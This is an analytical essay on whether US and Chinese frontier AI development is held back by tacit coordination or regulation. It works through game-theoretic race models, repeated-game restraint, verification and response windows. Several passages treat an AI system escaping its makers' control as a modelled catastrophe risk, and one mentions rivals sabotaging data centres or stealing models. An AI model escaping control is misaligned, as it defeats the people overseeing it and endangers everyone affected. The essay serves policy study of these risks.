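# Are rival national AI programmes restrained by tacit coordination or by regulation?

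## The question and how to recognise tacit coordination

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and no treaty limits how fast either country may go. Both governments regard the technology as a source of economic and military strength, which gives them reason to hurry. They also have reasons for restraint, which here means developing or releasing less than they could, or doing so later. One possible explanation for any restraint is tacit coordination, in which each side holds back because it sees the other doing so and expects it to continue, although neither has promised anything. Another is regulation, the legally enforceable duties that a state places on developers. There are several other possible explanations, and they can all look alike to an outside observer.

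In the United States the developers are private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which raise their own capital and choose what to train. The federal government buys from them, funds some research and uses export controls to limit the sale of advanced chips to China, but it does not run their laboratories. In *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (The Indian Express, 2026), Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, wrote that Donald Trump, at his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, wanted to leave AI development largely as it was and let the Department of Justice rein in companies if needed.

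China's leading developers are companies too, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, but the state is more closely involved with them. It supports the industry with public money and national plans, and its policy of military-civil fusion steers civilian technology towards the armed forces. The companies still have clear commercial ambitions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions a roadmap towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain, which Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu announced together with more than $53 billion of investment. Neither country has a single project with a single director, so "national programme" is shorthand for a country's frontier developers plus the state bodies that fund, direct or constrain them.

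Competition runs at two levels, as Reddy points out. A company that delays a product, spends heavily on safety or withholds a powerful capability may lose ground to domestic rivals in the competition for users, developers and high valuations. A government that restrains its companies may give an advantage to the other government. Restraint at one level may not produce restraint at the other. When one American company pauses, as several did in 2026, its domestic competitors may carry on, and the pace of the American programme (how fast its best models improve) may hardly change. The company may also have paused because of legal or customer concerns that had nothing to do with China.

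### Coordination without an agreement

The standard account of how people coordinate without talking comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling. He starts with a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have not arranged where to meet. Guessing where she would go if left to herself does not help him, because she is trying to guess where he will go, and she knows that he is guessing too. Each has to think of a place so obvious that the other will be sure it is obvious to both. Game theorists call such a place a focal point. Schelling also asked a small and, he admitted, unscientific sample of people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if nothing had been arranged. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and virtually all of those people chose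 noon.

Schelling used the term tacit bargaining for cases in which the parties' interests diverge, unlike those of the couple in the store, and they cannot or will not negotiate openly. In one of his exercises, two commanders each want as much territory as possible without a clash, and each must order troops to a line on a map without consulting the other. Most respondents drew the line along a river on the map. The fifteen who didn't drew fourteen different lines. The river may favour one commander, but the other cannot make a counter-offer, and a mismatch would be worse for him than losing the land.

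Schelling's military example is poison gas, which the European belligerents of the Second World War did not use against each other on the battlefield. He considered this understanding largely tacit, though it had antecedents. "No gas" needed no explanation, whereas a subtler limit, such as gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. Enemies who can only guess at each other's rules cannot settle such questions. Schelling concluded that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. For example, an enemy can expect troops who fall back to a river to stand there, but cannot tell where they will stop if they fall back a little way beyond it.

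That conclusion matters for AI because pace is a matter of degree. "Somewhat slower than we could go" gives a rival nothing to recognise or match. If Schelling is right, a tacit understanding between Washington and Beijing would more likely form around a conspicuous line, such as a kind of system that neither side builds or a kind of release that neither side makes. He also noted that a proposal can work without a reply. If one parachutist remarks before the engine fails that he would head for the highest hill, the other will probably go there even if he thought the idea stupid. A public statement by one government could work the same way. Schelling's analysis mainly helps show where to look for the terms of such an understanding, and he did not claim to know how often tacit coordination succeeds.

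### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Whether tacit restraint can last depends on what each side would do if it were confident about what the other would do. The central idea is equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Sitting together at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer the other shop.

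Two simple games dominate the argument about AI. In both, two states each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers below rank the possible results for one state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and only their order matters.

| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| We race, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| We hold back, the rival races | 1 | 1 |

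In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. The trust dilemma, also known as the stag hunt, swaps the top two results, so mutual restraint ranks first. A state might rank them that way if it fears that even winning a hurried race would produce a system nobody controls. Each state's best reply is then to do whatever its rival does. This gives two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

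Schelling's mechanism can clearly help in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where a state would race even if it felt certain of its rival's restraint. Repetition can change this, because each side can then reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

### What else could hold a programme back

Restraint has at least five possible explanations besides tacit coordination, and there may be no restraint to explain. The clearest way to tell these possibilities apart is to imagine the rival pulling rapidly ahead.

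| Explanation | Why the programme goes no faster | If the rival surged ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit coordination | It expects the rival to hold back too | It would speed up |
| Regulation | The law forbids or delays some work | It would stay slow until the state changed the law |
| Explicit agreement | The parties have stated a commitment, binding or not | It would allege a breach, and might withdraw |
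| Self-interest whatever the rival does | The risks or costs outweigh the gains on their own | It would carry on as before |
| Deterrence by threat | It fears what the rival would do to it | It would stay back while it believed the threat |
| Inability | It lacks chips, power, money or know-how | It would want to speed up and could not |
| No restraint | It is already going as fast as it can | It would have nothing in reserve |

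Some of these overlap. Self-interest is the hardest to separate from tacit coordination, because a state that coordinates tacitly is also serving its own interest. A state is coordinating with its rival only if its decision to pause depends on the rival's. When Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause can be in a state's self-interest, they include both states that would pause only if the rival did too and states that would pause whatever the rival did.

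Deterrence also involves watching the rival, but the penalty is different. A state that breaks a tacit understanding loses the other side's restraint, while one that defies a deterrent threat suffers some further harm, perhaps sanctions or an attack on its data centres. A deterrent threat may also restrain only one side.

Regulation and tacit coordination can operate together. A government may keep a strict law only because it expects the rival government to keep a similar one. Its companies are then obeying regulation, while the government is tacitly coordinating with its rival. Recognising this coordination depends on knowing why the legislators keep the law, and the companies' compliance shows little about that.

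### Why similar behaviour proves nothing

If the best models in both countries improved more slowly for a year, that would not by itself show that the two governments had an understanding. Competition lawyers are familiar with the temptation to infer an agreement from similar behaviour, because companies that fix prices seldom leave a written contract.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, warns against inferring coordination from similar behaviour. When a drought cuts the supply of wheat, farmers will probably all get higher prices without having agreed to anything. Petrol stations on the same road may raise prices by the same amount on the same day because crude oil has become more expensive. For AI, the equivalent of the drought might be a worldwide shortage of memory chips, or a training method that stops producing gains for everyone at once.

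Pricing is harder to interpret in markets with only a few sellers. The FTC (1999) explained that each seller in such a market sets its price partly by the reaction it expects from the others. This can raise prices and reduce output without any illegal agreement. Lawyers call this behaviour conscious parallelism.

In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered what parallel conduct can prove. Customers had sued four regional telephone companies that, by the customers' account, controlled at least 90% of local service in the 48 contiguous states. The complaint alleged that none had seriously tried to enter another's territory, although the opportunities looked attractive. The chief executive of one had said that doing so might bring in "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Court held that the complaint should be dismissed. It reasoned that staying out of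 each other's markets was as consistent with each company pursuing its own interest as with a conspiracy, so the customers had to offer facts that pointed towards an agreement. The parties agreed that stronger evidence would include several competitors making complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing at the very same time, for no other discernible reason.

The legal analogy is limited. The Court was separating agreement from everything else because the statute required an agreement. Conscious parallelism was lawful under that test, but between states it is very close to tacit coordination. With AI, the difficult distinction is between two programmes that hold back in response to each other and two that slow down separately because of the same outside conditions. The rule of evidence still applies, because matching behaviour is consistent with both explanations and choosing between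 them requires additional facts.

### Four tests

A claim of tacit coordination between the American and Chinese programmes should meet four conditions:

1. The programme does less than it could.
2. No law and no shortage explains the gap.
3. The programme would stop holding back if the rival advanced.
4. Each side can observe the other.

Evidence of unused capacity might be a finished model that a developer withholds from the public, or a training run that it could afford but has postponed. Slow progress alone is not enough, since a slow programme may already be using all its capacity. Checking for laws and shortages then rules out cases where regulation or inability explains the whole gap between what a programme appears able to do and what it does.

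The condition that one side would drop its restraint if its rival moved ahead best distinguishes coordination from self-interest. It is also the hardest to check, because the rival may not have moved ahead. The best evidence would be a past episode in which one side did so and the other visibly dropped its restraint. Earlier statements by officials or executives about what would change their minds are weaker evidence, but still useful.

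Observation matters because a state cannot make its conduct depend on something it cannot see, and it has to see it in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI, holds that restraint by one country leaves it exposed while restraint by both benefits each, and that an agreement lasts only while each country still has time to answer a breakout, a secret advance by one side while the other holds back. That period is the response window, and an unspoken understanding needs one at least as much as a signed agreement does. AI makes observation difficult because it is harder to count than planes or missiles, and estimates of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

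A claim of tacit coordination that fails any of the four tests is doubtful. Even if it passes all four, the restraint could still come from an explicit agreement, since a party to a treaty may also resume work when the other side cheats, or in some cases from deterrence. Ruling these out requires searching the diplomatic record for promises and threats.

### The main positions

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank cited by Roussel and colleagues, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues argue that pausing becomes rational for both states once they judge the harm from losing control of the technology to be great enough. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, mutual restraint depends on the response window. Rendall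 and colleagues write that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, while China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, and they want Washington to pursue safety both on its own and with others. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States is leading and will continue to lead. Reddy, in The Indian Express, expects the two governments' dialogue to produce no limits on capability, and sees more room for incident hotlines, shared testing methods and checks on who may use the most dangerous models.

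## Models of a single contest: when rivals race and when they hold back

Whether two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how each ranks the four possible results. Several researchers have tried to derive that ranking from more basic factors, such as how far ahead one rival is, how much the winner gains and how bad an accident would be. In most of their models, each side chooses only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

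### Why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and a careless team can beat a more capable one. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30% risk of one.

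Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win somewhere from 0 to 1, depending on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At full enmity, a team regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

In a simple case, knowing the teams' capabilities raises the risk of disaster. Take two teams at full enmity, with capabilities equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose both teams know both capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. The weaker team will give up all its safety rather than lose, so the stronger one can keep a safety level of 0.3 at most, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is about 67%. Now suppose that neither team knows either capability, including its own. A small cut in safety then improves a team's chances only slightly, and a large cut isn't worth the added risk. Each team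 settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%.

The case is invented, but it agrees with the general result. *Racing to the precipice* found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. The danger also grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

This is compatible with the idea that tacit coordination requires each side to observe the other, because the two claims concern different kinds of knowledge. In the 2013 model, the teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make one irreversible choice, so they cannot see a rival cutting corners and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continually. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in that model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival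 reacts. So knowing a rival's strength can make a one-off contest more dangerous, while seeing its conduct helps if there is still time to respond.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, examines how incomplete information about rivals' differing capabilities affects investment in safety, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Roussel and colleagues cite it to support the claims that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly level, and that restraint becomes easier when the contest is less decisive, meaning that the winner gains a smaller advantage over the loser.

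### From four inputs to four worlds

Roussel and colleagues adapted the 2013 model to two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state can win safely, lose safely or suffer a catastrophe, which hits both states whoever caused it. Four inputs determine which choice pays better:

- The **capability gap (Δ)** is the frontrunner's lead, combining computing power, research progress and economic size. Zero means parity.
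- The **winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C)** is a multiple of the value of a safe win. Armstrong and colleagues treated disaster as no worse than total subordination to a rival. Roussel and colleagues let it be far worse.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** blurs the effect of the gap. When it is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

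If a state that paused wins, its system is certain to be safe, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control, which is a catastrophe for both states even if the rival paused. Racing also makes a state faster, which the model represents by adding 0.15 to the racer's side of the capability gap. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

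One state always wins in this model, even if both pause. A "pause" is therefore a slower but perfectly safe route to superintelligence, which makes it more attractive than an indefinite moratorium would be. Because one state always wins, σ does not really represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, although Roussel and colleagues describe it that way.

Suppose the states are level (Δ = 0), the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win worth 1, so the expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races alone wins about 82% of the time, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing is therefore the better choice when C exceeds about 1.59 if the rival pauses, but only when C exceeds about 8.86 if the rival races. The table gives one state's expected payoffs for three values of C.

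| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | We race, rival pauses | Both race | We pause, rival races | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Preemption |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Safe Harmony |

In Preemption, mutual racing is the only stable outcome, and at C = 1 the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. In Trust, the payoffs form a trust dilemma, where mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, each side does better by pausing, whatever its rival does.

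Subversion, the fourth world, appears only when one state is well ahead. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway. The laggard sees that this gives it a chance to overtake, and races. Keeping W and σ as before, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these ranges of C:

| Capability gap (Δ) | Frontrunner's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
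|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | none | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |
| 0.3 | 95% | none | none | below 3.93 | above 3.93 |

The Trust world shrinks as the gap grows and disappears at a gap of about 0.13, where the frontrunner would win roughly four times in five. In this model, tacit coordination requires the rivals to be fairly close. If one country has a commanding lead, any restraint it shows is unilateral, and the other country either races to exploit it or pauses out of fear of catastrophe.

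Even in the Trust world, a state needs some confidence that its rival will pause. At parity and C = 2, it should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 79% likely to pause. At C = 5, about 20% is enough. Leaders who fear a catastrophe more therefore need much less trust in the rival before pausing.

### Where there is something to coordinate

A pause in Safe Harmony and a pause in Trust would look the same from outside. In Safe Harmony, each state holds back in its own interest and would do so even if the other did not. The physicist Max Tegmark argues that states would behave in roughly this way, restricting uncontrollable AI to protect themselves. If he is right, Washington and Beijing could both hold back without any understanding between them, tacit or explicit, because neither would need to predict what the other will do.

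The Trust world is a trust dilemma, so the result depends on what each state expects the other to do. It is the only one of the four worlds in which tacit coordination can affect the result.

The boundary is less clear when one state is ahead. At a gap of 0.1 and C = 5, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, while the laggard would race if the frontrunner did. The laggard's restraint is conditional, but the outcome doesn't depend on trust, because the laggard can work out that the frontrunner will pause for its own reasons. A laggard's willingness to resume racing is therefore weak evidence of coordination unless the frontrunner's restraint is also conditional.

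### What the numbers rest on

Roussel and colleagues assume values for W and σ, and vary C and the capability gap. They measured none of these inputs for the United States or China. The gap is the easiest to estimate, since analysts can compare models, chips and spending, but nobody has a formula for converting these comparisons into a value of Δ, such as 0.1 or 0.3.

The 15% risk has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is opinion. Roussel and colleagues draw on surveys covering more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They also note that median forecasts of human extinction often sit around 5%, and that an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These are estimates of how advanced AI might turn out in general, whereas the 15% in the model represents the extra risk if a racing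 state wins rather than a state that paused. The model treats a win by a state that paused as perfectly safe.

If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, and gains correspondingly less speed, the range of C (the cost of catastrophe) that produces Trust at parity narrows from 1.59–8.86 to 2.93–5.16. Doubling σ to 0.2 while keeping the risk at 15% moves the range to 0.76–2.16. More uncertainty makes pausing attractive at a lower C, but it also turns much of the former Trust range into Safe Harmony. If losing carries no penalty (W = 0), both states pause at any value of C.

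Roussel and colleagues claim that leaders increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, American opinion polls, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the international summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain. This evidence shows growing concern, but we can't infer from it whether the people who would decide put C at 1 or 5. Rendall and colleagues write that the current Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. The model also treats each country as one rational actor, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government's short-term decisions made to win elections may conflict with the country's long-term interest.

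### The argument that the race is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the trust dilemma by a different route. They start from two beliefs that advocates of a race already hold, and argue that these beliefs count against racing. The argument runs as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, including the power to overcome other states' nuclear deterrents.
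2. States understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
3. A race therefore risks war, because a state that expects to lose has reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories first.
4. A race also risks losing control of a system that could overwhelm any army and that improved too fast for anyone to develop ways of controlling it.
5. Even a controlled system would give the few people running it enough power to end democracy at home.
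6. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to.

They illustrate the conclusion with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. This threshold is low, but it is only illustrative because the payoffs are.

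The first premise is open to serious doubt. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it need not dominate one at level 29. Winning would then be decisive only with a long lead, which may be hard to keep. A rival can train its own model on the leader's outputs or sabotage the leader's data centres. It can also steal the leader's model, since AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five levels of cybersecurity, and only the fifth is designed to stop the best-resourced states.

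The main reply is that AI which speeds up AI research could quickly open a long lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that no state stayed in control, in which case no state would have won. They do not regard these points as conclusive. If they are right, the effect on the trust dilemma is mixed. A lower winner's advantage favours restraint in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the Trust range falls to 0.81–5.91 at W = 0.7 and parity. But Katzke and Futerman derive the danger of war, and much of the danger of losing control, from the premise that winning is decisive. Without that premise, they have less reason to rank mutual restraint so high.

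Whether states are rational and well informed is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. Officials who dismiss it have no reason to race for it or to fear losing control of it. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either country would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something seemingly harmless, although they think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The threat to democracy may worry citizens more than the leaders who would hold the new power.

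Step 6 depends on comparing mutual restraint with racing alone, the comparison that distinguishes a trust dilemma from a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is weakest here. Katzke and Futerman expect loss of control partly because competition pushes states to hurry, but a lone racer whose rival has truly stopped is under less of that pressure and could be more careful. The risks of provoking an attack and of very rapid improvement would remain, so the contest may still be a trust dilemma.

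Their own numerical example shows how a state could end up racing. Suppose Washington thinks its own project has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that if it abstains there is a 20% chance of China building superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own project. Washington will build, but it would hold back if it put the Chinese risk below 10%. Its choice depends on what it believes about China, as the trust-dilemma reading predicts.

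*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". Pausing alone always reduces security by this measure, so both states race. However, the formula has no term for catastrophe, so the result rules out by assumption that the risk of one would restrain them. Two equally matched states that cared only about this measure would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race only if ψ were above 1. If ψ were below 1, they would prefer to race, and there would be no dilemma unless they also cared about safety.

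The trust-dilemma reading is narrow in scope even if its premises hold. Katzke and Futerman apply it only to projects aimed at superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. A country could therefore refrain from a superintelligence project and still develop general-purpose models as fast as possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the racing advocates' view and revise it in three steps to show how the ranking might change. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters.

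| Stage of the argument | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they admit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, since racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. The second makes the payoffs from racing alone and mutual restraint equal. Only the third creates a trust dilemma, by raising the payoff from mutual restraint above that from racing alone. Much of that increase comes from measures that governments would have to arrange openly, such as joint safety research, shared testing rules and checks on compliance. A silent understanding would provide few of them. If it provided none, the payoff from mutual restraint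 would stay at 3, the same as from racing alone, and any doubt about the rival would push a state towards racing.

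## Models of restraint without a treaty: repetition, observation and threats

Washington and Beijing choose between racing and holding back with every large training run, and each can base its next choice on what the other has just done. This matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, because if they chose only once, each would do better by racing even if it were confident that the other would hold back.

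### How repetition can sustain restraint

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan uses a prisoner's dilemma to model a single stage of a monitored pause. Each state gets 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. If one races while the other holds back, the one that races gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Playing the game over many rounds is a separate exercise that only illustrates the logic.

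Suppose each state follows a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, holding back until it sees the other race and then racing for ever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. δ is low if leaders are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round. One unit of payoff in every future round is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), today.

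A breakout gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 at once. If the rival always notices, the state that broke out then gets 1.0 instead of 2.5 in every later round, a loss of 1.5 each time. Restraint therefore pays when

0.7 ≤ 1.5 × δ/(1 − δ)

Solving for δ gives a minimum of (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 0.32, so leaders could still hold back even if they cared only a third as much about the next round as about the present one.

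Detection is rarely certain. If the rival notices a breakout with probability q in each round, the immediate gain stays at 0.7 but the expected loss shrinks to 1.5q per later round. The condition becomes

δ ≥ 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5q)

With a 25% chance of detection, δ must be at least 0.7/1.075, or about 0.65. This threshold is the same whether the state plans to cheat once or keep cheating until its rival notices, because each further round of cheating carries the same risk and reward.

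| Chance of detection per round | Minimum weight on the next round (δ) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.48 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.90 |

The threat to race is believable here, because a state whose rival is racing gets 1.0 by racing too and only 0.6 by waiting. But repetition does not guarantee restraint, because racing remains the best reply if each state expects the other to race in every round.

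*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that cooperation of this kind needs patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions, and that AI development lacks them. But observation need not be perfect, as the table shows. Patience can make up for poor observation, though as observation worsens, the patience required soon exceeds what many governments have.

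### Misread signals

So far the model has included missed breakouts but no false alarms. Suppose an alarm sounds in 5% of rounds when both states have complied, and in 25% when one has cheated. Cheating then adds only 20 percentage points to the risk of an alarm. A state that cheats also has less to lose, because a false alarm may end the restraint anyway. The minimum δ rises from 0.65 to 0.73. Even if both states are patient enough, a false alarm ends their restraint after 20 rounds on average.

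Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem among companies. A member of a cartel sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce, so a low price may mean that somebody is cheating or just that demand is weak. In their model, the companies respond to a low price with a temporary price war and then go back to colluding. They do this even when nobody has cheated, because otherwise any member could overproduce and blame weak demand.

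The equivalent for two states would be to race for a while after each alarm and then stop. With the alarm rates above and a δ of 0.9, four rounds of racing would be enough to deter cheating. An observer who saw this racing might conclude that the states had no understanding, even though the racing was how they enforced it.

However, AI fits this pattern badly. A price war can leave a market much as it was, but four rounds of racing would leave both states with more capable models, and perhaps with a new leader. People may also be less forgiving than the theory assumes. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested Green and Porter's theory in an experiment. It found that monitoring was a key factor in collusion, but that permanent price wars described participants' behaviour better than temporary ones.

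In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, the political scientists Downs and Rocke apply tacit bargaining to arms races. They cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin for a cut that would be large enough to notice and easy to reverse. The United States would temporarily halve its nuclear forces by sending half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and mothballing half its strategic bombers. It would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and make the change permanent if it did.

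Downs and Rocke simulated an arms race in which one side did not know whether its rival would match such a gesture, answer with a smaller one, or go on building regardless. The simulation also included biased perception, and they noted that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining "almost impossible", while a smaller one would be historically naive. To see how bias could undermine bargaining, suppose each side notices only 80% of the other's cuts and matches what it notices. A cut of 10 brings a reply of 8, then 6.4, and the fifth reply is only about 3.3, although both sides believe they are reciprocating in full.

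*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists deliberate deception, imperfect intelligence and problems of control among the sources of uncertainty in arms races. For AI, control may be the hardest of these. If an American company starts a large training run on its own initiative, the Chinese government has to judge whether the US government chose to race or failed to stop the company.

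### When no later round follows

Punishment works only if the state that broke out can still suffer it. Suppose a breakout has a probability d of winning for good, so that the winner gets 3.2 in every later round. Otherwise the rival notices in time and both race. The condition for restraint is then

δ ≥ 0.32/(1 − d)

At d = 50%, the minimum δ doubles to 0.64. Above about 68%, no amount of patience is enough, because δ cannot exceed 1.

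A known end date also destroys tacit restraint. If both states knew that one of them would have a decisive system by a certain round, both would race in that round because they would have no future cooperation to protect. Expecting this, they would also race in the round before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. Uncertainty about the date helps to prevent this, but tacit restraint would still weaken as leaders came to believe that such a system was close.

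Whether AI could end the contest in this way is disputed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could overturn nuclear deterrence. He argues that a disarming first strike would be extremely complex and impossible to test realistically, and that the defender could use decoys, randomise its behaviour or disconnect systems from networks. If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race could still protect itself, so d stays low and repeated restraint is easier to sustain. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, which may differ from what it can do.

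### The risk of being seen

States often don't want more openness, even though every result so far improves when they can see each other better. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to show that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. According to a Belfer Center summary of *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the information that confirms compliance can also reveal other military capabilities or targets.

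Coe and Vaynman's argument concerns negotiated arms control, but it also applies to tacit restraint. A country that let its rival see where its large data centres were and what ran on them would be easier to trust, but it would also give the rival a list of targets and perhaps show it how to train better models.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone". Outsiders can observe the distinctive infrastructure that nuclear technology requires, but AI's civilian and military uses are so hard to separate that inspecting military systems means looking into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose making military systems distinguishable, for instance through separate hardware or watermarks, and having a cartel of leading states and companies enforce the standards, which two rivals could hardly arrange without talking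 to each other.

### Gan's model of a monitored pause

Gan's paper quantifies how long a state has to respond. It models a leader and a follower six months behind, as AI increasingly automates AI research. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

If the leader stops, the follower catches up in two ways. In the simplest version of the model, its own research covers a fixed distance, a, each month. Diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's published or copied work, closes a fixed share, k, of the remaining gap. The gap, G, therefore shrinks by a + kG per month, and the catch-up time is

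(1/k) × ln(1 + kG/a)

where G is the gap at the moment the leader stops. The follower has less and less left to learn, so the last stretch is slow. In Gan's example, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, and closing a six-month lead takes 12 months.

The catch-up time shrinks as a pause goes on. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months during the pause, which doubles its research capacity every year. A follower that breaks the pause late starts with the same model but much more computing power. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap between the countries' models has not changed. The response window is the catch-up time minus the leader's restart time, which the main example sets at zero.

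The payoffs are calculated from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
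| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out, the rival pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
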